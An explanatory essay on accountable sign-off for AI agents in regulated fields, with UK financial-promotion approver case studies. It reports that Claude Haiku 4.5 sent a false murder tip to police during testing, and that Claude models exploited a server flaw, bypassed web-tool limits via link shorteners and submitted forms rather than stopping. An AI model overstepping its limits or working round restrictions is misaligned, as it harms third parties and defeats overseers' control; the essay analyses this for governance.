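# Requiring accountable human or firm sign-off before AI agents act in regulated domains

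## What accountable sign-off is and why it is proposed for AI agents

Accountable sign-off is a legal arrangement in which an unlicensed party may take certain actions only after a licensed person or firm has approved them, and the approver is responsible for that approval. Hospitals use a version of it when a senior doctor countersigns a student's order, and UK law uses one for investment adverts, which a licensed firm may approve for an unlicensed company. Medicine and investment advertising are regulated domains, which means the law reserves certain activities in them for licensed people or firms. One proposal for governing AI would extend the arrangement to AI systems that act in such domains. A person or firm that the law can hold responsible would have to approve before the system makes a payment, files a document or prescribes a drug.

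### AI agents and consequential actions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world rather than only answering questions. For example, a system that lodges an appeal against a parking fine on the council's website is acting as an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to appeal is not. An AFP news report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), describes agents as systems that take multi-step actions "without human supervision". This definition includes the lack of supervision that a sign-off rule would change.

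Agents largely choose their own steps, and the people who use them are often surprised by what they choose. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes giving an agent a screenshot of a stray scrollbar in some software and asking it in one line to find the cause. He left the room, and when he came back a few minutes later, the agent had opened a browser window on his machine and was steering it to the faulty dialog. It then opened a second browser. Nothing went wrong, and the initiative was welcome for a problem this small, but he had approved only the goal and had not asked for any of the steps the agent chose.

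Most of what an agent does needs nobody's approval. Sign-off is for consequential actions, which are hard to reverse and can either cause loss or change someone's legal, financial or medical position. In finance, these would include transferring a client's money, placing a trade or taking out a loan in someone's name, but not comparing mortgage rates. In medicine, they include issuing a prescription, changing a dose or cancelling a referral, but not summarising a patient's notes. In law, they include filing a claim, serving a notice or accepting a settlement, but not drafting any of these, at least until somebody sends the draft.

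The line between actions that need sign-off and those that don't is not always clear. An agent that buys the wrong shares can sell them a minute later, but perhaps at a loss, which could be a few pounds or much more. A patient can appeal against a refused insurance claim, but may go without treatment during the appeal. An action too small to need sign-off on its own can have serious consequences when an agent repeats it ten thousand times. Any law would have to draw the line somewhere, and firms would then have a reason to design their agents to act just short of the point where sign-off is required.

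### What sign-off is, and what it is not

Sign-off means approval by an identified person or firm that is legally responsible for that approval. The definition requires both approval and legal responsibility, and either can easily exist without the other. A manager who approves a payment may be identifiable but owe nothing to the person whose money it was. A company may be liable for what its software does even though nobody there approved the specific action.

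Sign-off differs from licensing, though people often confuse the two. A licence covers everything its holder does within a field, so a qualified doctor can write a prescription without asking anyone. With sign-off, someone who holds a licence approves a single act or a described class of acts, and the actor doesn't need a licence of its own. An authority could conceivably license AI agents directly, by testing a system once and then letting it work. The nearest thing today is probably the "system card" that the AI company Anthropic publishes with each model it releases, which describes how the model tends to behave. No authority grants a system card, and publishing one neither approves a particular payment or prescription nor makes anyone answerable for it.

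Monitoring differs from sign-off because it comes after the agent has acted. A firm that reads its agent's logs can find a bad action, undo some of the damage and change the system. This is worth doing, but it doesn't prevent the original action. The firm also has to find the bad action among all the harmless ones, whereas a sign-off rule brings the action to the approver.

Much agent software stops before certain steps and asks the user to click "allow". This permission comes before the act, as sign-off should, but it lacks the accountability of sign-off. The user needs no qualification to click, no law specifies what the user must check first, and no regulator can penalize a user who clicks carelessly. Often the person who clicks isn't the person who would suffer. The click records consent, and a software company may later cite it to argue that the user should bear the loss, which is close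 to the opposite of what sign-off is for.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

A 2026 incident shows what can happen when an agent acts under rules and monitoring but without sign-off. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about a real unsolved murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia Police Department collects information from the public. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was about a killing and had a tip form, which the model filled in.

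The tip began "I may have information regarding this case" and reported a sighting of someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the text and Anthropic's remark that the site contained no description of a perpetrator.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Until then the police knew nothing about it. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached the centre that vets such information. The police still called the delay "unacceptable", and The Straits Times quotes their objection to an AI system presenting invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

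The model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But they did not rule out submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny reports from Anthropic's own account. So the people who wrote the instructions had listed the kinds of harm they thought of and missed one.

Monitoring also worked, but slowly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that most of the cases Anthropic disclosed came from a review of transcripts, the logs of what a model did in each run. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic later widened it to runs in which the model could reach the internet. Reviewers looked first for severe incidents, then for lesser ones. This order is sensible for so many logs, but it means that reviewers find lesser incidents,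 such as a false tip to the police, later.

The incident is limited evidence for requiring sign-off. No law reserves the giving of tips to licensed people, so there was no sign-off rule in Philadelphia that could have failed. Safeguards at the receiving end kept the practical harm close to nil. One case also can't show how common such actions are, and as Rijo points out, Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. But the same sequence could recur with a more dangerous action. An agent acts without prior human review, the written limits happen not to cover the action, and the firm finds out ten weeks later. If the action were a prescription, the patient might finish the course before the firm found out.

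An approver who read the tip would almost certainly have stopped it, since it takes no police training to know that a language model has not been standing on a street in Philadelphia. But firms automate runs like this one so that nobody has to read each step, and requiring an approver to do so removes much of the reason for automating.

### Five questions for any sign-off scheme

Sign-off schemes vary a great deal, and a scheme that sounds strict can turn out to require almost nothing. Five questions bring out most of the difference:

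1. Who may approve?
2. What must the approver check?
3. Does an approval cover one action or a class of actions?
4. Who pays the approver?
5. What does the approver lose if the approval was wrong?

The law can let anyone licensed in the field approve an AI agent's actions, or it can require a separate permission, because approving work takes a different skill from doing it. It can also make either individuals or firms responsible for approval. Losing a career is a stronger threat to an individual than a fine is to a firm, but a firm is more likely to have the money to compensate a thousand people.

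Sign-off schemes tend to be weakest in specifying what the approver must check. A check may concern form (are the required warnings there?), truth (are the statements correct?) or substance (is this a good treatment for this patient?). The Philadelphia tip would probably have passed a check of form, since it politely answered the question the site asked, but it would have failed any check of truth. If the law requires only that an approver "approve", a busy approver will drift towards the quickest check.

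Sign-off can be per-action, where somebody approves each action before it happens, or within limits, where somebody approves a class of actions in advance, subject to numerical or other limits. If an agent pays a company's invoices, per-action sign-off means that somebody would have to approve every payment. Under sign-off within limits, the approver might allow the agent to make any payment below £500 to a supplier on an agreed list, up to £5,000 a day, without further approval. The approver still answers for what the agent does inside those limits, but exercises judgement when setting them rather than when each payment is made.

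Anthropic's instructions to Claude Haiku 4.5 were limits of a sort, though without a legally responsible approver, and they illustrate two drafting problems. First, they listed what the model must not do, so anything the drafters had not foreseen was permitted. A list of permitted actions is safer, but it also blocks harmless actions that nobody thought to include, which interrupts more work. Second, the ban on "destructive" submissions left the model to judge what counted as destructive during an automated run, whereas a ceiling of £500 needs no interpretation.

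Either kind of scheme also needs a barrier that the agent can't get round. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents into four groups. Besides the sensitive forms, these include cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Fortune describes another case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when the model cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". If the duty to obtain sign-off exists only as a sentence in an agent's instructions, the agent may treat it as another restriction to work around. It is much better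 to enforce the duty in a payment system that blocks any transfer without an approver's code.

Who pays an approver matters because the approver's income can depend on the decision. If the party seeking approval pays a fee for each one granted, an approver who refuses loses both the fee and the customer, who can then try another approver. A salary from the firm that runs the agent creates a similar but less direct pressure. Payment by the public or by the people at risk would avoid this, but neither group usually has an easy way to hire an approver.

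An approver may stand to lose nothing, a fine or compensation payment, or their career. Even a large penalty has little effect if it is rarely imposed. An approver who earns £1,000 per approval and faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £100,000 fine has an expected penalty of £100, and so can profit from approving nearly anything.

Bad answers to these questions produce two familiar failures. Rubber-stamping means signing off without doing the check that the signature is supposed to certify to the public. Approver capture means that the approver comes to serve the party it checks, through fees, ownership, shared staff or dependence. A captured approver will approve things it should refuse, even if it reads everything carefully.

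A volume limit partly remedies rubber-stamping by capping how many approvals one approver may give in a period, or how much may happen under a single approval. If an honest check takes ten minutes, one person can do 48 in an eight-hour day, so someone who signs 500 that day has not checked them all. Without a limit, an approver can sell far more approvals than it has time to check, which defeats the purpose of sign-off as much as dishonesty would. A cap set too high allows the same thing while appearing to be a safeguard. Caps also don't prevent capture, because a captured approver can give wrong approvals even when it has time to check.

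### The case for and the case against

Sign-off is proposed partly because courts cannot fine an AI agent and professional bodies cannot strike one off. The company that trained the model, the firm that deployed it and the customer who typed the request can each blame another. Sign-off names one of them before anything goes wrong, so an injured person knows whom to pursue. It also gives the named party a reason to check the action while they can still refuse it. This early check matters because compensation can correct a mistaken payment but does much less for a patient who has taken the wrong drug. Medicine, law and finance already have registers, disciplinary bodies and approvers of various kinds, so legislators would not have to create these institutions.

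But sign-off also brings delay, expense and false comfort. An agent is useful largely because it works quickly and at all hours, and requiring a person to approve each action slows it down and confines it to office hours. If an agent proposes 400 consequential actions a day and a proper check takes three minutes, the checks require 20 hours of skilled work a day, or two and a half full-time staff. Large firms could bear this expense more easily than small ones, and some customers who might have had cheap help from an agent would get no help at all. People faced with 400 approvals may also start to skim, and a signature doesn't show whether the signer read what they approved. A customer who would have been wary of an unsupervised agent may then trust one that has a professional's name attached, and be worse off than if sign-off were not required.

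## Paid approvers of UK financial promotions before 2024

The current UK rule on sign-off for investment adverts came fully into force in December 2001, and until February 2024 almost any licensed firm could sell its approval to an unlicensed company. Few existing schemes are as close to what people propose for AI agents, because the approver is a business that charges a fee and is legally responsible for what it approves. The approvers' record before 2024 was poor. They passed misleading adverts for investments that later failed, and two of them had almost no money when investors asked for compensation.

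### How section 21 works

Section 21 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* starts by banning people acting in the course of business from inviting or inducing anyone to invest. Regulators call such an invitation a financial promotion, and it can be a brochure, a website, an email or an influencer's post. The ban also covers anyone who causes a promotion to be published, so a company can't avoid it by hiring a marketing agency. A breach is a criminal offence.

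The Act lets a company promote an investment if it is an authorised firm, meaning one licensed under the Act, or if an authorised firm has approved the content of the promotion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, writes the rules that the approver must apply. The main rule is that a promotion must be "fair, clear and not misleading". As the FCA explains in *Introducing a gateway for firms who approve financial promotions* (2022), the approver may approve only a promotion that complies with the rules, and must withdraw its approval if it learns that the promotion no longer does.

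Approval covers the content of the promotion, not the quality of the investment. A firm can lawfully approve an accurate advert for a business that will probably fail, as long as the advert is honest about the risk. But an advert can mislead by omission, so the approver should refuse a brochure that leaves out a charge that would have put investors off, even if every sentence in it is true.

The Treasury has made some wide exemptions from the ban. An unlicensed company needs no approver if it promotes certain investments only to people with high incomes or assets, or to "sophisticated" investors, some of whom certify themselves by signing a statement. These promotions are also exempt from the fair, clear and not misleading rule. In 2022 the FCA wanted the Treasury to tighten the exemptions, and recognised that stricter approvers might lead more companies to use them. International Adviser's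 *FCA issues fresh warning over unregulated loan notes following firm failures* reports that in 2026 unlicensed firms were still asking people to certify themselves as wealthy or sophisticated in order to sell to them. Companies would have a similar incentive to avoid a sign-off rule for AI agents if customers could waive it by ticking a box.

Section 21 matters a lot for some investments because the law regulates little else about them. A minibond is a loan note that a company, often a small one, sells to the public and that the buyer usually can't sell on. Issuing minibonds is not a regulated activity, so the FCA generally can't make rules for the issuer or control how it spends the money. The approval of the advert may be the only point at which a licensed firm has to look at the scheme.

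### Who could approve

Before 2024, any firm licensed under the Act could approve promotions. The FCA tested whether a firm was fit for its own line of business, but did not separately test whether it could judge other people's promotions. The FCA found firms approving promotions for products unrelated to their permissions or expertise.

Letting any authorised firm approve promotions made more sense when the scheme began. Most authorised firms were then traditional financial businesses, and regulation covered a narrower range of products, so a firm asked to approve a promotion would probably have understood it. Parliament and the Treasury later brought many more kinds of business under the FCA, and each newly authorised firm also gained the right to approve promotions. As a result, a debt counsellor could approve a promotion for a solar energy bond, although nobody seems to have decided that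 this should be allowed.

Approvers did not have to tell the FCA that they were approving promotions, so the FCA had no complete list of approvers or of what they had approved. It had to rely on tools such as software that searched websites for approved adverts, and it often discovered an approver only after investors had lost money.

In December 2022 the FCA reported that it could identify 39 firms that had approved promotions and could still do so. Four were medium-sized and the rest were small. Slightly under half of the approvers it knew of had supplied figures, and these firms had approved at least 10,080 promotions in three years. The FCA thought the true total could be more than double that. It had ten live enforcement investigations into approvals and had restricted several firms' approval work in the previous three years.

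If the firms that supplied figures were about 19 of those 39, they approved an average of around 530 promotions each in three years, or three to four a week. A competent firm could probably check that many properly, though a few firms may have approved far more than the average. The FCA had no data on how many approved promotions broke its rules, so the failure rate is unknown. Ten investigations is a lot for a market of a few dozen known firms, even if some investigations concerned the same firm.

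Almost all the approvals the FCA knew of were for high-risk investments, partly because companies with safer products tend to have their own licences or borrow from banks. A market in approvals therefore attracts the customers who most need checking and who gain most from a lenient approver.

### Independent Portfolio Managers

Independent Portfolio Managers, an investment manager, approved promotions for two sets of minibonds, Secured Energy Bonds and Providence Bonds. Investors lost about £15 million when the bonds failed.

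Secured Energy Bonds plc was the UK subsidiary of an Australian company, CBD Energy. It raised around £7.5 million from more than 950 people to install solar panels on British businesses and land, and promised investors 6.5% a year for three years and then their money back. Independent Portfolio Managers approved the invitation document in October 2013. It also agreed to sit on the company's board as a corporate director and to be the "security trustee", which would seize the company's assets for investors if it defaulted. The invitation used all of this as a selling point, stating that Independent Portfolio Managers would "verify all the documents and communications presented to you" and that investors' money had "a level of security not normally associated with this type of bond".

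The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, examined the security documents in 2018 after a complaint from an investor it calls Miss C. The trustee could act only after certain events, such as a payment 90 days late or the start of insolvency proceedings. The company had also promised not to dispose of its assets outside the ordinary course of business, but the trustee could not step in if it broke this promise. CBD Energy took about two-thirds of the money to cover its own cash shortages. When administrators took over the subsidiary in January 2015, they found less than £25,000 in its bank account.

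CBD Energy, the parent company, had also guaranteed the bonds, but the guarantee was weak, judging by the figures in the invitation. The company had net assets of roughly £10 million, including less than £1 million in cash, and had lost more than £22 million in the year to June 2012.

The invitation warned that investors might not get their money back. The ombudsman accepted that this warning would have covered a fall in the value of the solar projects, but he did not accept that it covered a security arrangement that let the company give the assets away. He also took care not to judge with hindsight. In his view, Independent Portfolio Managers could have seen that it should refuse approval just by reading and thinking about the invitation and the legal documents behind it, including the deed that appointed it as trustee.

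The ombudsman first had to decide whether investors could complain about an approver at all. Independent Portfolio Managers argued that its only client was CBD Energy, for which it had provided a "section 21 service". This was a serious argument, because Miss C had never paid the firm or received advice from it, and the ombudsman service had at first turned investors away on similar grounds. The service changed its position after the investors took legal advice.

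The ombudsman eventually reasoned that Independent Portfolio Managers had gone beyond approval and helped to arrange the investment, by acting as trustee and director and by letting the issuer advertise the firm's expertise. Arranging investments is a regulated activity, and investors can take complaints about it to the ombudsman. The ombudsman treated Miss C as a customer because the firm had provided the security arrangements for the benefit of people like her, even though somebody else paid for them.

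So the decision did not establish that an investor can complain about an approver that only approves promotions. In 2022 the FCA proposed no change to the ombudsman's compulsory powers over approvals. An approver could answer to the regulator for a bad approval while the people who relied on it had no easy way to claim. A similar scheme for AI agents could easily have the same gap. A patient or client would need a right to claim against whoever approved the agent's action, because the approver's contract would normally be with the firm that runs the agent.

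The ombudsman upheld Miss C's complaint and ordered Independent Portfolio Managers to refund her investment with a modest return and pay £500 for her distress, but the firm had no means of paying similar awards to hundreds of people. Bondreview, a blog that follows unregulated bonds, describes the firm's finances in *IPM liquidators report, FCA drops case despite £16m investor losses*. The firm's last accounts, from March 2016, showed net assets of £128,475. When the administrators of Secured Energy Bonds claimed £5.6 million from it, the firm disputed the claim and said it had no insurance to cover it. The FCA cancelled the firm's licence in June 2018 over an unpaid fee of £1,660.23, and the firm went into liquidation that November.

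The Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), which pays customers of failed authorised firms from a levy on the financial industry, then paid compensation. The FSCS's *Independent Portfolio Managers Ltd* estimated that 2,000 people were potentially affected. According to Bondreview's *Providence and Secured Energy investors compensated in full*, the scheme paid out about £10 million, split evenly between the two sets of bonds, with each investor receiving up to £50,000. The money came from firms that had nothing to do with the approvals, and indirectly from their customers. The liquidators later reported that the FCA had closed its investigation into the firm and its directors without taking action.

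Bondreview had warned in 2018 that compensation would create a bad incentive. A bond issuer could ask a friend to set up a firm, obtain the easiest licence to get, and approve a misleading brochure. If the bond failed, the approver would fail too, and the FSCS would repay the investors. The example was hypothetical, and Bondreview later conceded that compensation in the real case had depended on the firm's extra roles as trustee and director. Compensating the investors was defensible because they had relied on a check that the law required, but funding compensation from a general levy does nothing to make the next approver more careful.

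### Equity for Growth

Equity for Growth (Securities) Limited was a small corporate finance firm licensed in 2008. It approved promotions and also had "appointed representatives", unlicensed businesses that may do regulated work because a licensed firm takes responsibility for them. Two of its representatives, Amyma and Hunter Jones, sold minibonds using brochures that Equity for Growth had approved.

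The FCA's *Final Notice* (2026) covers January 2018 to August 2019, when the firm approved 36 promotions. The FCA found that seven of them, all long brochures called information memoranda, were misleading. The seven promoted bonds from four issuers, and investors bought about £15.3 million of these bonds during the period. None of the seven disclosed the sellers' commission, which ranged from 15% to 27.5% of the money they raised.

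The issuers took this commission out of investors' money, which raised the return they had to earn on the rest. One of them, MIX2 Limited, offered investors 12% over 12 months and let sellers charge up to 20% commission. If commission took the full 20%, only £80 of each £100 was left to invest, and the company had to earn 40% on it within a year to pay investors the £112 they were due.

Investors who bought without a salesman also paid for commission. Another issuer, Asset Life, sold £300,000 of bonds directly and owed no commission on those sales. It paid £186,000 in commission on its other sales, about 12% of the £1.546 million it raised in total. This came from all its investors' money, so the direct investors bore a share without knowing it.

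Equity for Growth knew about the high commissions when it approved the brochures. It didn't know the exact average commission, because this depended on how many bonds each seller would sell, but it could have required the issuers to disclose the range and explain the uncertainty. More time or expertise would have made no difference. A volume limit wouldn't have helped either, since the firm approved fewer than two promotions a month.

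Three of the four issuers later went into administration or liquidation. Investors had made about 131 complaints to the ombudsman service by the time the case reached the High Court in December 2025. It had decided eleven and upheld ten, awarding about £324,500 in total. Some of these complaints were about representatives who had sold people with no investment experience bonds meant for wealthy or sophisticated investors. One investor waited more than two years for Equity for Growth to pay his award.

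The FCA had restricted the firm's business in October 2024 and asked the court to wind it up. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Equity for Growth (Securities) Limited*, the judge, Agnello (2026), valued the firm's assets at £40,236. About £288,000 of insurance remained for investors' claims, but only for those about two groups of companies. The claims against the firm came to around £2.7 million. The firm disputed nearly all of them and said it could pay any that succeeded from future profits once the FCA let it trade again. But its revenue in 2024 was £30,382, and even the claims its director conceded might have merit came to £541,600. Agnello ordered the winding-up on 25 March 2026.

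The FCA censured the firm that July, nearly eight years after the last of the seven approvals. It would have fined the firm £386,467, but the firm's creditors, including the investors it had misled, would have borne the cost. The claims passed to the FSCS, and Professional Adviser's *FSCS declares mini bond-linked firm failed* (2026) reported that month that the scheme had declared the firm in default.

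### How issuers capture approvers

Approver capture can start with the fee. Equity for Growth earned £17,500 for approving seven brochures for the four issuers, or £2,500 per brochure. If a firm refused to approve a brochure, the issuer could take it to another authorised firm, and the FCA would probably never hear of the refusal.

The fee was the smaller part of what Equity for Growth earned from these issuers. It made about £62,800 more by handling investors' money, placing bonds and acting as security trustee. It also depended on its representatives, who paid it a retainer and an hourly rate for compliance services. According to the FCA, the representatives took about £1.2 million in commission on the four issuers' bonds. The bonds would have been much harder to sell if a brochure had disclosed a 20% commission, and several people the firm did business with would have lost out. The FCA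 did not find that the firm kept quiet about the commission for this reason, but an approver in that position has a strong incentive to do so.

Independent Portfolio Managers had a similar conflict because it was approver, trustee and director. Its other roles gave it a stake in the launch of the bond. If it had refused approval because the trustee's powers were too weak, it would have been objecting to an arrangement it had agreed to join. These roles also looked like extra protection, and Miss C told the ombudsman that they had given her great comfort.

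The most direct way to capture an approver is to control the licensed firm, by buying it, founding it or putting a pliable person in charge. The FCA vets anyone who wants to buy a controlling stake in an authorised firm, but an informal arrangement may escape that check. In a small firm, influence over one person may be enough. The FCA's *Warning Notice Statement* (2026) concerns "Individual A", who was chief executive of a small authorised firm and was also responsible for its compliance and its financial promotions. A firm that gives all three jobs to one person has nobody else responsible for stopping a bad approval. In April 2026 the FCA proposed to take action over Individual A's conduct. A warning notice is not a final decision, and Individual A can contest it before the FCA's Regulatory Decisions Committee, which may disagree.

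### Approvers without capital

Legal responsibility is meant to make an approver careful, and the approvers in these cases had plenty of it in principle, but a limited company can lose no more than it has. Independent Portfolio Managers had net assets of about £130,000, so it had the same amount at stake whether a bad approval cost investors £200,000 or £15 million. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". The firm's assets were less than 1% of what investors lost, so nearly all the benefit of a more careful check would have gone to other people.

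An approver can also transfer its assets before claims arrive. Independent Portfolio Managers sold its minibond business in 2016 to a company under largely the same ownership, and Bondreview found no sign that the buyer had paid anything for it. The liquidators asked about the money and got no substantive answer.

Fines have the same weakness. They can also start too low, because the FCA bases them partly on the revenue the firm made from the breach, which for an approver can be tiny compared with the harm. The FCA put Equity for Growth's revenue at £96,367, including interest, and took 15% of it because the breach was serious. That gave £14,455, or about 0.1% of the value of the bonds sold. The FCA recognised that this would not deter anyone, so it added £400,000. A discount for settling reduced the total to £290,100, and the FCA then added the £96,367 as profit to be surrendered. Nobody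 was able to pay the resulting sum, which may have weakened its deterrent effect on other approvers.

Making individuals personally liable would make it harder to avoid paying by liquidating a company, although few individuals could repay £15 million either. Requiring approvers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital would make more money available to compensate investors, and an insurer might refuse to cover an approver that took too many risks. Equity for Growth had two insurance policies, but its lawyers' fees could be paid from one, and the other covered only claims about the Magna and Dolphin groups. Investors in anything else its representatives had sold could not rely on either policy.

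## London Capital and Finance: a sign-off process that checked nothing

London Capital & Finance (LCF), a company in Tunbridge Wells, sold minibonds to 11,625 people and owed them about £237 million when it collapsed in January 2019. It had told investors it would lend their money to carefully chosen British businesses. Its compliance director, Floris Huisamen, had a thorough-looking three-step process for checking what it told them, but he used it to sign off promotions that, in the regulator's view, he must have known were misleading.

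### From an outside approver to self-approval

Until June 2016 LCF had no licence, so section 21 required an authorised firm to approve its promotions. Huisamen designed that firm's process for approving them, as the FCA explains in its February 2024 notice fining and banning him. He began working for LCF in February 2016. In June LCF became an authorised firm itself, with a credit-broking licence unrelated to selling bonds, and in July he joined its board. Any licence allowed LCF to issue its own promotions, and Huisamen ran a copy of his process inside the company.

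The outside approver was not very independent. Gloster (2020), in *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*, identifies it as Sentient Capital London. In September 2016 the FCA wrote to Sentient about misleading statements on LCF's website, and Sentient's compliance officer co-signed the reply. The FCA's staff didn't notice that the same person was also LCF's compliance officer.

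LCF had been open about why it wanted a licence. In its February 2016 business plan, it told the FCA that the wider permissions it was requesting would "allow the firm to approve its own documentation". The FCA granted it narrower permissions that year.

### Three forms

The first form, the verification schedule, listed every statement in the promotion with a space beside each for the evidence. Huisamen and LCF's senior managers signed it. The second was a checklist of the FCA's rules on promotions, which Huisamen ticked off. On the third, he declared that the promotion was fair, clear and not misleading.

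The verification schedule was sensibly designed and was the only one of the three forms that called for a check of facts. But Huisamen relied on the senior managers' word for the evidence column instead of looking at documents, and he left the wording of each statement unchanged. He also didn't compare the promotions with the loans LCF had already made. Because the first form had no evidence behind it, the ticks and the declaration certified only that the managers stood by their own claims.

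He often skipped forms as well. The FCA's announcement of the ban refers to hundreds of promotions that he signed off, and its notice gives dates for 23 of the main ones. These are the forms he completed himself:

| Type of promotion | Number | Verification schedule | Rule checklist | Declaration | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information memoranda | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Website versions or pages | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
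| Brochures | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 11 | 11 | 18 | 1 |

He completed 40 of a possible 69 forms, and did all three steps for only one promotion. Colleagues may have filled some of the gaps, since somebody else signed the declaration for the last memorandum. The form he completed most often was the declaration, which took the least work. A web page titled "LCF Lending Process", which described the checks LCF supposedly made on borrowers, received only a declaration.

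Huisamen skipped steps on the grounds that brochures, emails and web pages took their statements from the information memoranda, which had already been through the process. That would have been reasonable if they had, but he had taken only one of the nine memoranda through it himself. For the bond called Series 11, he completed the brochure's checklist on 4 June 2018, the day before he signed the memorandum's verification schedule. Reusing text also allowed unchecked claims to spread. At least 21 promotions repeated the assurance that LCF lent no more than 75% of the value of a borrower's assets, although most of the borrowers had almost no assets that LCF could have sold.

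Many investors first came across LCF through material that wasn't among the 23. More than a third of investors had visited comparison websites that LCF secretly funded, according to the FCA's October 2023 notice censuring the company. A typical page listed an LCF bond, paying 8.95%, above bank and building society accounts paying around 2%, as if they were the same kind of product.

### What a £1 million loan cost the borrower

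LCF told investors that a borrower paid a set-up fee of 2% of the loan, and that LCF kept two percentage points of the interest. If the bond paid investors 8% a year, the borrower would pay 10%. LCF did not tell them that it also deducted 25.5% of each loan to pay for marketing and other services. On a loan of £1 million, the fee and this deduction came to £275,000, so the borrower received £725,000 but owed the full £1 million, plus interest on all of it.

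Suppose the loan ran for three years. The borrower would have to pay £100,000 at the end of each year and repay the £1 million at the end of the third. The return *r* that it had to earn on the money it received is the solution to:

725,000 = 100,000/(1 + *r*) + 100,000/(1 + *r*)² + 1,100,000/(1 + *r*)³

This gives a return of about 24% a year. At that rate the £725,000 grows to roughly £898,000 in the first year, and £798,000 remains after the interest payment. That grows to £988,000 in the second year, leaving £888,000 after interest, which grows to the £1.1 million the borrower needs by the end of the third year. If the 2% set-up fee had been the only deduction, the borrower would have received £980,000 and needed to earn about 11% a year. An investor who read the memorandum carefully could have worked out the 11% but not the 24%. The FCA uses the same loan as its example but refers only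 to "commensurately high rates of return".

Reading the promotion more closely would not have revealed the problem. Under a heading about hidden fees, LCF promised to make no deductions "on the interest paid by the Bond". That may have been literally true, because the money came out of the loan, not the interest. To see that the promise was misleading, somebody had to compare a loan agreement for £1 million with a bank record of £725,000 leaving LCF's account, which would have taken a few minutes.

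LCF's claims about its lending were just as easy to check against its actual business. It said it reviewed a borrower's performance over the previous three years. Nine of its twelve borrowers were less than a year old when they agreed their loans, and seven of those were only days or weeks old. LCF agreed to lend £7 million to one company incorporated three days earlier. Incorporation dates are on the public register of companies, so a checker with no financial training could have found the contradiction.

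Huisamen also missed, or ignored, an error that a check of the documents alone should have caught. LCF sold some of its bonds as suitable for an ISA, a UK account for saving or investing tax-free. The rules for the relevant kind of ISA required bonds to be transferable, and the LCF memoranda stated plainly that these bonds were not. The day after he signed off the first ISA memorandum, a third party warned him that two lawyers had advised against calling the bonds ISA bonds. He accepted the contrary view of the senior managers, who had no legal qualifications and had told the lawyers to stop work on the question. LCF sold £108 million of these bonds to 8,388 people.

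### What Huisamen knew

Huisamen already had much of the information he needed to assess the promotions. He knew about the 25.5% fee before he became a director, thought it too high and wanted LCF to negotiate it down. In September 2016 he recorded in LCF's conflicts register that the borrowers' boards consisted of "a similar group of people for all companies", with close ties to LCF's managers. In January 2018 he wrote in a compliance report that it was unclear whether the borrowers owned the assets they had pledged, and that several borrowers were using the same assets as security. Between March and June that year he signed off at least 11 more promotions containing the 75% assurance.

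In about October 2018 he learned by chance that LCF had excused all its borrowers from making payments. He understood that LCF could then pay existing investors only with money from new ones. He nevertheless signed the verification schedule for a new memorandum on 12 November. A colleague who didn't know about the payment holiday relied on that schedule to sign the declaration the same day, so the second signature added no independent check.

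The FCA found that Huisamen was reckless and lacked integrity, but made no finding about any criminal offence. By the FCA's account, he did some real compliance work in reports and emails to his colleagues, but kept that work almost entirely separate from his approvals. The forms had no place to record his doubts, and he didn't treat them as a reason to refuse approval.

### The penalty

The FCA banned Huisamen from regulated financial work and fined him £31,800, or about 1.3 pence for every £100 that LCF owed its investors. Based on the seriousness of the misconduct, it first set the fine at 30% of his £151,825 income over the 22 months the misconduct lasted, or about £45,500. It then reduced the fine by 30% because he settled, and allowed him to pay in four instalments over two years.

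The amount of harm has little effect on a fine calculated this way. Even at the highest level of seriousness, the fine would have been only about £60,700 before the discount. The FCA can increase a fine for deterrence, as it did with Equity for Growth, but it decided that £45,500 was enough to deter Huisamen and others.

The fine alone seems unlikely to persuade a compliance officer to refuse a signature. Huisamen earned roughly £83,000 a year, so the £31,800 fine took less than five months' gross pay, more than five years after his last signature. A compliance officer who refuses to approve the company's main sales document may lose the whole salary within weeks. The ban is a much stronger threat, because several years out of a profession can cost far more than the fine, but it will worry a 35-year-old more than somebody about to retire. LCF itself paid no fine because it was insolvent.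 The FCA would otherwise have ordered it to pay about £237.2 million in restitution. The public bore part of the cost, since the Treasury decided to compensate investors whom the ordinary compensation scheme didn't cover.

The people who ran the scheme face much larger consequences. In November 2024 the High Court found in a civil case that LCF was a Ponzi scheme, as A&O Shearman's *UK High Court Finds London Capital & Finance Plc to be a Ponzi Scheme* (2024) reports. The next month the judge held some of the defendants liable for £211 million for dishonestly assisting the fraud, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Operators of London Capital & Finance's Ponzi scheme liable for £180mn* (2024). LCF's former chief executive was also jailed for six months for breaching a restraint order, and Law360's *Former LC&F Boss Fails To Cut Sentence For Contempt* reports that he lost his appeal to reduce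 the sentence.

The Serious Fraud Office brought criminal charges over the collapse itself only on 16 November 2026. Its *SFO charges eight over London Capital & Finance collapse* (2026) reports that seven people were charged with conspiracy to defraud and another with concealing criminal property. They are due to appear in court for the first time on 7 December 2026, and no criminal court has yet decided whether any of them is guilty. The announcement does not mention Huisamen.

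### What the regulator did with the warnings

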